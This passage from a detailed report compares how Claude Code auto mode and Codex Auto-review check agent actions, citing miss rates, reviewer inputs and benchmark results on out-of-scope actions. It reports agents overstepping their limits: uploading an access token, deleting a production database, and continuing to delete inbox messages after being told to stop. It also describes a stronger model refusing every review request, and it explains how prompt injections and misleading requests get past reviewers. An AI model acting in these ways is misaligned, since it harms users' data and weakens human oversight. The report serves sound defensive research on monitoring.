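These error rates are per tool, and a mistake about a tool can do more damage than a mistake about one action because the proxy stores its labels. If it mistakes a deletion tool for something milder, every call to that tool will escape the rule until someone notices. Ordinary tools would probably cause fewer errors, since Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes ones. However, the people who labeled the tools worked from the same descriptions as the sorter and never looked at the code. If a description leaves out an upload, both the sorter and the human labelers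 would miss it, and the test would count the sorter's answer as correct. Yan concludes that the sorter isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

### Rules that users write in advance

Even a perfect sorter needs rules to apply. Yan's user study removed sorting errors by fixing each action's category in advance, and examined how people use such rules. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned tasks and seven *overreached*, meaning they went beyond those tasks. One of the seven was buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each participant used one of three designs.

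| Design | How it handled the 18 actions | Average prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The participant allowed or refused every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Automated review | An AI model allowed 8 actions and referred 10 to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules by consequence | The participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private information | 10.9 | 39.6% |

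The rules removed about two-fifths of the prompts but blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving each action did and 14.5 points less than automated review did, though the second difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules also didn't reliably save time over approving each action, because participants needed time to set them up.

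The 35 participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the action came up. They faced 245 overreaching actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of those, or 67%. People who reviewed every action individually approved only 40% of the same kinds of overreach. If the rule-writers had refused prompts as often as that group did, their rules and refusals together would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than reviewing every action did, and with fewer prompts.

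Yan's study doesn't show why these participants approved so much. Setting rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger, but participants reported a similar sense of control in all three designs. The automated reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to the participant, so every miss in that group also came from a person's approval.

Firmer rules would not have solved the problem, because most of the categories mixed wanted and unwanted actions. Spending covered the lounge pass but also a $35 airport ride that the task required. Deleting covered an old work timesheet that the user never mentioned and a duplicate itinerary that the assistant was supposed to remove. Choosing "never" for all four categories would have blocked all seven overreaching actions, but also six of the eleven required ones. Choosing "never" only for private information would have blocked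 two overreaching actions without interfering with the task, but participants couldn't know that when they wrote their rules, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient but still asking for approval before messaging new ones. AWS similarly advises tying standing approvals to a specific command, set of arguments or resource. Such rules can separate the airport ride from the lounge pass, but they do so by looking at the arguments, so they no longer sort by kind alone.

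Sorting by kind did work for the five actions that fell outside all four categories. The assistant searched the inbox for trip confirmations, added the trip to the calendar, corrected the time of an event, looked up the travel time to the airport and drafted an itinerary. All five were part of the task and ran without a prompt. But Yan had assigned the categories by hand, putting reading private messages under private information and the inbox search in no category, although both involve reading personal correspondence. A sorter given only the tools' descriptions might well have treated them alike.

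The study was a simulation that took about 11 minutes, with no real money or data at risk. People who use their rules for months might learn to write better ones or tire of the prompts that "ask" produces.

### Where kind is enough

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the severity of harmful actions taken with a set of office tools. All 14 read-only tools are at the lowest level. Of the ten tools that change something, five can be at different levels depending on the details. Sending an email is more severe if the recipient is outside the organization, which a monitor can check from the arguments. Canceling a meeting is more severe if outsiders are due to attend, and the monitor may have to look up the meeting to check.

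A fixed tier is enough for reads of ordinary data and for local edits that are easy to undo. An organization can let both run without approval and save most of the attention that approving every action would waste on them. Reads of sensitive data need an exception, which depends on what the agent is reading and not just on the kind of action. A fixed tier can also work for actions that are always serious and seldom needed, since a person has time to check each one.

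Fixed tiers fail for tools that can do many different things. A tool that runs shell commands has the same name and description whatever command the agent enters. Yan's sorter can't distinguish a harmless command from a dangerous one because it doesn't use the arguments of individual calls.

General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run any code, are a large part of what agents use. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 MCP tools with an AI model and found that general-purpose tools made up 14% of the tools but 45% of downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads going to tools that change something, rather than only read or analyze, rose from 27% to 65%. Downloads are only a rough guide to how often agents call a tool, and human experts agreed with the model about which tools were general-purpose only 72% of the time.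 Still, the trend suggests that the actions easiest to sort by kind are becoming a smaller share of the total.

Knowing that an action is a code push reveals little about its risk. Pushing the billing fix to a private repository shares it with the programmer's colleagues, which is routine, but pushing it to a public one publishes the code to everyone, along with any passwords or customer records in the test files. The tool, its description and the command can be identical in both cases, because the repository is made public or private in the hosting service's settings. A fixed tier for pushes must either interrupt the programmer for every routine push or let the leak through.

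## How do Claude Code and Codex decide which actions to check?

A monitor could tell the routine push from the leak if it knew the repository was public and read the request behind the command. But reading every action that closely takes time, and most of what a coding agent does doesn't warrant it. Claude Code and Codex therefore use fixed rules to allow the easiest actions and send the rest to an AI reviewer. Anthropic's system for Claude Code, *auto mode*, selects actions for review mainly by kind, while OpenAI's system for Codex, *Auto-review*, selects those that would leave the sandbox.

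Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a password it found. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared database as a test copy. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in a file or web page and the agent follows them. A model could also pursue goals of its own, though Anthropic said in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. Anthropic tuned the reviewer for overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had examples of both from internal testing. In one logged incident, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

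### Rules first, then a reviewer

Auto mode checks each action in a fixed sequence and stops at the first step that settles it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the sequence begins with rules the user or the organization has written. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up an approval prompt, and an allow rule usually lets the action run. Auto mode suspends only very broad allow rules, and Anthropic warns that a narrow one can still let through a destructive argument the rule's author did not expect. Users can turn on a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the reviewer, but they then have to wait for each verdict.

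If no rule applies, the agent can read and edit files in the project folder without review, because the programmer can inspect the edits later in the version history. Edits to some files, including the agent's own settings and the scripts that run when a terminal opens, go to the reviewer wherever the files are, even when an allow rule matches. These edits could cause harm long after they are made.

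Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. In the design Anthropic published in March, the review has two stages. The reviewing model first gives a one-word answer, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. The action runs unless the model would block it, in which case the same model rereads the same text and reasons through the case before making the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage seldom runs.

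The reviewer applies rules written in ordinary language. In March it had more than 20 default block rules, covering actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on sources the agent has no reason to trust, or bypass other people's review. Anthropic now lists more than 40 kinds of blocked action, some very specific, such as deleting files from a shared temporary folder by wildcard instead of by name.

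A few rules are absolute. For example, if the agent tries to send secrets to an outside service, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Most other rules don't apply when an exception covers the action or the user has asked for exactly that action. According to Anthropic, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites a repository's shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

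### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's earlier tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and CLAUDE.md, the file where programmers keep standing instructions for a project. Anthropic withholds everything the agent writes in its own words, including its reasoning, and all tool output. Anthropic's description covers review requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the review while serving the agent's model, so the reviewer's input there may differ.

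Withholding the agent's prose prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. For example, the agent might wrongly claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a server was definitely its own. Withholding tool outputs protects the reviewer from prompt injection, because hostile text usually arrives in a file or web page that a tool has fetched. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address "for validation". The reviewer doesn't see the file, but it does see the agent sending passwords to an address that the user never mentioned, which is enough reason to block the action.

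In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs to the reviewer's input made it worse at judging overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. A reviewer that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

The main drawback is that the reviewer can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Similarly, in the billing example, the reviewer would receive the faulty deletion pattern and the request to clear out last month's test files, but not the file listing that shows last year's invoices under the same pattern. It might still block the command because mass deletion in cloud storage is on its list,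 but it might block a correct pattern for the same reason.

The agent itself reads tool outputs, so Anthropic added a second check. Separate software scans each output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like a prompt injection.

The reviewer also checks each task that the main agent delegates to a *subagent*, a second agent that does part of the job. The main agent's instruction to the subagent takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never wanted would look fully authorized. The reviewer checks the task at the moment of delegation, when it can still see that the main agent chose it. It checks again when the subagent finishes, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If the second check finds a problem, the main agent receives a warning along with the results.

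### Cleaning up old branches

In one case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of changes to a project. It can exist on the programmer's own machine, on the server colleagues share, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select the old ones, and issued a command to delete every match.

In auto mode, the listing would run without review because it changes nothing. The first step would leave the deletion undecided unless one of the user's own rules covered it. Git, the version control program, deletes branches on a server through its push command, so if the user had allowed all pushes, this deletion could also run without review.

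Otherwise the deletion would go to the reviewer, since it is neither a read nor an edit inside the project. The first stage should flag a bulk deletion on a shared server. In the second stage, the reviewer compares the command with the request. Anthropic says the reviewer would block the deletion because the request was vague, the damage would be irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

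The reviewer can make that decision without reading the list of branches. But without the list, it can't check whether the branches were finished or whether some belonged to colleagues. Even if all of them were the user's own and long out of use, the reviewer would probably block the deletion, and the user would have to confirm it.

### After a block

After a block, the session continues. The agent receives a reason, often just the name of the rule, and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the decision. In the branches case, it could delete only the local ones or ask which ones the user meant. If the user then asked the agent to delete the branches on the server by name, the reviewer should treat that message as permission.

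To permit a blocked action, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Telling the agent "you can force-push" without naming the branch is not enough. Permission normally covers one action and not later ones like it. If the user says "don't push", the reviewer blocks even pushes that the default rules would allow, until the user lifts the ban. The ban can disappear in a long session, because the reviewer rereads the conversation each time and Claude Code condenses old messages to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

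After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. In March, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit. Now the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working and can go on trying.

Claude Code also denies an action if Anthropic's servers are reviewing the session and the check times out.

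### Results by stage

In March, Anthropic published results on three sets of actions: 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 overeager actions that agents had actually attempted, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | False-block rate, ordinary work | Miss rate, real overeager actions | Miss rate, invented leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
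| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage is meant to clear harmless actions that the first one flagged, and it cleared about 95% of them. It also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that reached it. Anthropic accepted these extra misses because the first stage alone would block one harmless action in 12 and interrupt the agent too often. The two stages together block 0.4% of harmless actions, so an agent would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions if the errors were spread evenly. In practice the errors probably cluster, since repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about some part of the user's infrastructure.

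Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls included reads and project edits, which the reviewer doesn't check. If they did, the false-block rate among the actions the reviewer does check would be higher than 0.4%.

The 17% miss rate is very uncertain because it represents only nine of 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. (The first-stage figure of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The set is small because it includes only dangerous actions that an agent attempted in a real session and that someone refused at the time or flagged afterward. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may also find harder to catch.

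Anthropic says the importance of the 17% miss rate depends on what the user would otherwise do. Stopping 83% of such actions is a large improvement for a user who had turned off all checks. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who carefully reads every command, although its later study of paid testers suggests that few people do.

### Seeing the danger, misjudging consent

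Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the reviewer had correctly identified an action as dangerous, such as a force-push, a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but had wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change awaiting review), and the reviewer treated this as permission to force-push. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer applied that approval to the new one.

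In these errors, the reviewer correctly identified what the commands did but misjudged what the user had authorized, so better knowledge of shell commands wouldn't fix them. Users' words often leave the scope of authorization unclear. A programmer who says "clean up the PR" may be happy with a force-push or strongly object to one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

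The diagnosis may rest on as few as five cases, if Anthropic's "most" refers to the misses among the 52 actions. The rule that permission must name the action and its dangerous detail directly addresses the diagnosed weakness. But Anthropic's August announcement gives no new figure for the 52 actions, so it's unclear how much the reviewer has improved on them.

### Context added since March

By August, Anthropic had given the reviewer more information about what an action would affect. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code now runs `git status` itself and tells the reviewer whether there are any. The agent can't slant this information because it comes from Claude Code. Developers can also attach notes to a tool's output for the reviewer to read.

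New data rules distinguish secrets from other sensitive information and set out where each may go. Anthropic said in August that the reviewer supports these rules by checking whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. In the current configuration guide, however, Anthropic says the reviewer assumes a repository is private unless its host and name suggest otherwise or the conversation contains evidence that it is public. The agent can run a command to look up whether the repository is public. But in requests that Claude Code itself sends, the reviewer receives only the command and not its output, so the user may have to tell the reviewer that the repository is public.

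The reviewer could therefore still allow the push of the billing fix to a public repository, because unknown visibility alone isn't a reason to block it and an ordinary code change breaks no other rule. If the reviewer had information that the test files contained passwords, it should block the push, because the data rules don't allow secrets to be sent even to a private repository.

Anthropic reports that the added context and other changes cut the miss rate on an outside firm's synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the updated reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. These attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would normally do unprompted, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work.

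When a command visibly goes beyond the request, the reviewer can catch it from the request and the command's arguments alone. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to grant a role with full administrative control.

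Some changes have loosened the rules. In March, the defaults blocked pushes to a project's main branch. They now allow a push to almost any branch of the repository the agent is working in, as long as the contents break no other rule. The March rules would have blocked the billing agent's push to main by default. To block it now, the reviewer would have to infer from the programmer's request that main was off limits.

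### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March as a research preview for Team customers. The August switch covered only individual and team plans. Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code, on every plan and through every cloud provider. Users and administrators can still choose another mode. Organizations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules start in manual mode, as do unattended runs that don't specify a mode. In those unattended runs, Claude Code refuses any action that would need a person's approval unless a rule or other software approves it.

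In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for individual and team plans. People use those apps for much more than programming, but the published results come from Claude Code. A user can't undo a mistaken email by restoring an earlier version, and a coding benchmark is weak evidence of how well the reviewer can judge whether the user meant to send it.

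Even in coding, false blocks are hard for outsiders to measure. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow people down. The figure could equally include many mistaken blocks that the agent worked around, because it doesn't show how many blocks were correct.

### Codex checks at the edge of the sandbox

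Codex uses its sandbox to decide what needs review. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the agent starts with no network access and can typically reach only the current workspace. The operating system enforces these limits, which OpenAI says also apply to any program the agent launches. In the billing example, Codex could read the files, edit them and run local tests without review. It would have to request permission for the push and the cloud deletion because both need the network.

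Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer handles commands that need more access than the sandbox allows, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders and first visits to a website. It also handles calls to outside tools whose labels or settings require approval, so it might never see calls to a tool that its server has wrongly labeled as harmless. The user must still give permission for Codex to control another application on the computer.

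The reviewer weighs the harm an action could do against how clearly the user asked for it. OpenAI (2026), describing how its own staff run Codex, says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk actions that the user has sufficiently authorized. The reviewer mainly checks for leaks of private data, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and irreversible destruction.

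Trębacz and colleagues say a separate agent reviews actions because the main agent, whose job is to finish the task, has an incentive to treat the sandbox's limits as one more obstacle. The reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run. OpenAI can also test and improve that decision separately from the rest of the product.

If routine requests keep reaching the reviewer, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox or adding a narrow rule instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. For example, OpenAI's own rules let Codex view proposed code changes outside the sandbox without review. The company's network settings also block a popular site for sharing text publicly.

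After a denial, Codex receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can overrule a specific denial, which lets Codex retry the action once. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

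### Seven denials in 10,000 actions

In OpenAI's snapshot of its internal Codex use, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions that reached beyond the sandbox and denied seven. The other 9,280 actions ran without review. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. OpenAI cautions that the proportions depend on the work and on how the user sets up the sandbox.

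The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes or whether the seven denials were justified. Trębacz and colleagues ran the reviewer on test cases to estimate how often it makes each kind of error.

| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections that run code, expose secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injections of all types, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |
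| Harder monitoring benchmark | 96.1% |

The two injection results differ because the reviewer allowed many of the deletions and changes to data. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly allowed them because it judged the harm not serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. That may be reasonable, but it means the catch rate depends heavily on what the test counts as harm. On the monitoring benchmark, a run counts as a success if the reviewer rejected at least one action, even if that action was harmless and the reviewer allowed the damaging one.

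To measure false blocks, Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on actions that OpenAI's staff had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% would be its false-block rate if the staff were always right. But people often approve commands without fully understanding them, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

The overeagerness result implies a miss rate of 9.7% for OpenAI's reviewer, compared with 17% for Anthropic's. The two figures don't show which product is better, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones, which may be harder to recognize. Both reviewers have also changed since these tests. OpenAI tested a reviewer that used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, and found that more powerful models were better at judging risk and the user's intent.

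OpenAI says that Auto-review is not a guarantee. Its adversarial testing found cases where someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command. OpenAI also does not intend Auto-review to protect against a model that hides its aims, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

### What each company withholds

The two companies made opposite choices about what to show the reviewer.

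| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the reviewer | Reads, most edits inside the project, and most actions that an allow rule covers | Anything the sandbox and rules already permit |
| User's messages | Sent | Sent |
| Agent's visible messages | Withheld | Sent |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | Withheld | Withheld |
| Tool outputs | Withheld | Relevant ones sent |
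| Facts from outside the conversation | Git status before some destructive commands | Read-only checks by the reviewer, which it seldom makes |

In the example of the old branches, a Codex reviewer could read the list that the agent retrieved from the server. If the list showed names and dates, the reviewer might notice that some branches belonged to colleagues or were still in use. But it would also read any misleading text in the list and the agent's claims that the branches were safe to delete.

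Withholding this material worked better in Anthropic's tests, but they covered only one company's model and a small set of actions, so the result may not hold for Codex. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in July, no prompt injections succeeded against auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against Auto-review, though the agents also ran on different models.

Claude Code and Codex have different blind spots because different actions skip review. Codex can run a command in its workspace that deletes a day's unsaved work without review, because the sandbox permits it. Claude Code would send the same command to its reviewer, along with the git status. But if a project already contains a script that uploads customer records, Claude Code's reviewer may see only the routine-looking command that starts it. Codex's sandbox would block the script's connection without inspecting the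 script. Claude Code users can get similar protection by turning on its sandbox.

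## Can a reviewer recognize a forbidden action without being told the rules?

A reviewer has to judge both how much harm an action could do and whether the user permitted it. The word "risk" tends to cover both, but the two judgments often differ. Deleting a production database is among the most harmful things an agent can do, but it is right if the owner asked the agent to retire that database. Deleting a colleague's old test files may do little damage and still be forbidden.

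Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the old files that experiments left behind for a range of tickets in the team's work tracker. Some of those files belong to a colleague. They are as old as the user's own files, the command to delete them looks the same, and the request doesn't mention owners. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case like this in which the agent proposed deleting the colleague's files and the reviewer approved. When the researchers specified in the request that the agent could delete only the user's own files, the reviewer blocked the same action.

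### Requests that leave out the limits

The case comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests written to test Claude Code's auto mode. The requests cover four routine tasks: deleting old code branches, canceling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting unhealthy services and deleting artifacts. Some name one target exactly, and others give a ticket range or say only that some old jobs "could use attention". Half concern a low-impact environment, such as a development queue, and half a high-impact one, such as a production queue.

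Each request has an answer key that lists what the agent may change. A target is permitted only if it has the right ticket number, owner and environment. The broadest requests omit the word "my" and ask the agent to remove "the stale jobs", but the key still forbids removing other people's jobs.

Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 forbidden actions, or 81%. In 51 of those cases, the agent edited a file inside the project folder, and auto mode doesn't review such edits. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and artifacts in files there, and an agent that couldn't find the usual command often edited the list directly. Few real projects store live records that way, so this part of the miss rate may not apply to most of them.

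The reviewer also missed 64 of the 91 forbidden actions it did read (70%), and it blocked 22 of 69 permitted ones (32%). It therefore blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones. With auto mode on, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% with no checks.

Higher stakes made auto mode block more of both kinds of action.

| Environment | Forbidden actions blocked | Permitted actions blocked |
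|---|---|---|
| Low-impact | 8 of 67 (12%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| High-impact | 19 of 75 (25%) | 16 of 46 (35%) |

One would expect this from a reviewer that can detect possible harm but has little evidence of what the user permitted. The comparison is exploratory. An AI model judged which actions were forbidden, though a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

Anthropic measured a far lower miss rate, 17%, but it used real sessions, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Neither figure estimates how often the reviewer errs in normal use.

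### Three reviewers and 143 out-of-scope actions

Yang and colleagues gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and to Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. They labeled the actions by running the answer key as a program, with no AI judge. An action was out of scope if it named any target not on the permitted list. The three agents proposed 143 such actions, and their reviewers approved most of them.

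| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved (miss rate) | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Permitted actions blocked (false-block rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 46% | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 7% | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 20% | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each reviewer judged the actions of its own agent, so the table doesn't rank the products. Codex normally runs commands inside its sandbox without review, but the researchers had it review those too.

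A reviewer that could not tell forbidden actions from permitted ones would block both at the same rate, so its miss rate and false-block rate would add up to 100%. For these three products the sums are 91%, 103% and 111%, and the difference in block rates was not statistically significant for any product. Samples this small could hide a modest ability to tell the two groups apart, particularly in Claude Code, but probably not a strong one.

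Stronger models were no better at recognizing forbidden actions. Yang and colleagues sent the recorded review requests to a stronger model from each product's model supplier. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but this was because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage of review, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On 224 permitted actions from another benchmark, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

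Even the default reviewers varied between runs. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs, so small differences in these results mean little.

More information about the system didn't reliably help reviewers catch out-of-scope actions either. The researchers rebuilt Qwen Code's reviewing procedure so that it could run with nine different models. Reviewers that saw the request and the agent's tool calls missed 58% of the out-of-scope actions. They missed 62% when they also saw the tool outputs, and 59% when they saw the current owner and status of each target as well. The false-block rate fell from 25% to 16%. With all the extra information, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

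This is because, for 132 of the 143 actions, the rule that put them out of scope appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool output. Without that rule, a reviewer could learn that an artifact belonged to a colleague and still have no reason to block its deletion, since some teams let anyone clear out old test files.

These may not count as errors, since no reviewer could have derived the answer key from what it read. A careful person might still have guessed that a request to clean up covers only one's own files, or might have asked. Some models do guess better than chance, but even the best of them missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the permitted ones.

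### Why plainly dangerous commands are easier

In Anthropic's study of paid testers, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands. A reviewer can do this and still miss most out-of-scope actions, because the two tests require different judgments. When a command is plainly dangerous, most of the evidence is in its text, and hardly any user would want it to run. A reviewer that recognizes the harm will therefore usually be right about whether the command is permitted.

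An out-of-scope action is often an ordinary command applied to the wrong object. An agent may be allowed to cancel job 4812 but not job 4819. The two commands differ by one digit and do the same amount of damage, so even a reviewer that judges harm perfectly will treat them alike. The 89% is somewhat reassuring for a company that mainly fears a wiped server, but it is little evidence of whether the company's agents will cancel other people's jobs.

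Vague requests also make agents more likely to propose such actions. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, none of the requests that named their target led to an out-of-scope proposal from Claude Code or Codex, and 3% did from Qwen Code. Among the broadest requests, 31% led to one from Claude Code, 75% from Codex and 31% from Qwen Code.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found a similar pattern on a wider range of work. They tested five combinations of agent and model, with approval turned off, on 69 operations tasks modeled on documented incidents and tool behavior. Each request had 32 versions, from fully explicit to vague. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong object, did more than the task required, or both. Uncertainty about the target caused most of the wrong-object errors. Agents were barely less likely to act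 when the wording placed the task on a shared or production system.

The researchers connect this to an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. An agent that was reportedly working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, deleted the company's production database and its backups. A reviewer might have stopped that deletion simply because it was so harmful. In most of the test cases, the forbidden action is not harmful enough to alert a reviewer in this way.

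### Adding one sentence

If the missing rule causes the misses, supplying it should prevent them. To test this, Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request, stating the scope of authorization. For the artifacts, it permitted deleting only those that were in the development environment, belonged to a user called alex, and belonged to the login component. It didn't list the files, so the reviewer still had to work out which ones met these conditions. Each product's reviewer then judged the same recorded actions again.

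| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, with scope | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, with scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The original rates differ from the earlier ones because the reviewers judged the actions afresh. Codex has a range because the researchers ran that test twice, and its drop in false blocks could be due to chance.)

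Making a reviewer stricter normally means that it misses fewer unauthorized actions but flags more harmless ones. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reports this trade-off in guardrails that score how much outside content influenced an action. At settings that flagged no harmless actions, two of these guardrails missed 75% and 62.5% of the unauthorized ones, and stricter settings flagged harmless actions. The scope sentence reduced both kinds of error, which suggests that it gave the reviewers information they had lacked.

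Once the reviewers had the rule, tool outputs became useful. In the common procedure, the scope sentence alone cut the miss rate from 58% to 9%. Adding tool outputs lowered it to 2%, and adding the targets' current attributes lowered it to 1%.

A command to cancel a job contains only the job's identifier, while the job's owner and project appear in the output of an earlier lookup. Reviewers missed 55% of the out-of-scope cancellations without the rule, and did no better when given the rule but not the lookup output, missing 60%. They missed 4% when given both the rule and the output.

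This is a drawback of keeping tool outputs, and any hostile text in them, away from Claude Code's reviewer. That reviewer still missed two actions, one of them because it lacked the tool output. Qwen Code's reviewer missed seven, five of them for the same reason. No hostile text reached the reviewers in this experiment, so it did not measure the benefit of withholding outputs.

Codex's remaining misses had a different cause. Its reviewer rates how well the user authorized an action and, separately, how much harm the action could do. Under the original requests, it rated 74 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as authorized. In the second run, with the scope sentence, it gave 76 of them a low authorization rating, so it usually recognized that they were out of scope. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In explaining 15 of the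 16 approvals, the reviewer described the action as reversible, limited or small.

Even a reviewer that knows an action is forbidden may allow it because the harm seems minor. That may be sensible when the user's wishes are uncertain. It is harder to defend when the user has just said which files the agent may touch, and even a small deletion can destroy a week of a colleague's results. Yang and colleagues conclude that the approval rules must specify how the two ratings combine.

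The sentence stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the researchers reran all 128 tasks on each product with the scope in the request, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons.

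Partial instructions may help much less. Yang and colleagues cite another experiment in which the instructions clarified only what the request's environment terms meant. Agents still hit wrong targets in 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything. Agents can also ignore instructions. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and kept going when she told it to stop.

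All the evidence on misses comes from one benchmark that its creators deliberately made ambiguous, so the share of everyday requests with a hidden rule could be much smaller. The scope sentences also came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Nobody tested sentences with a missing condition or the wrong owner. The miss rates of 8% to 26% therefore measure how reviewers perform after someone has worked out exactly what the agent may do.

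### When a block isn't a denial

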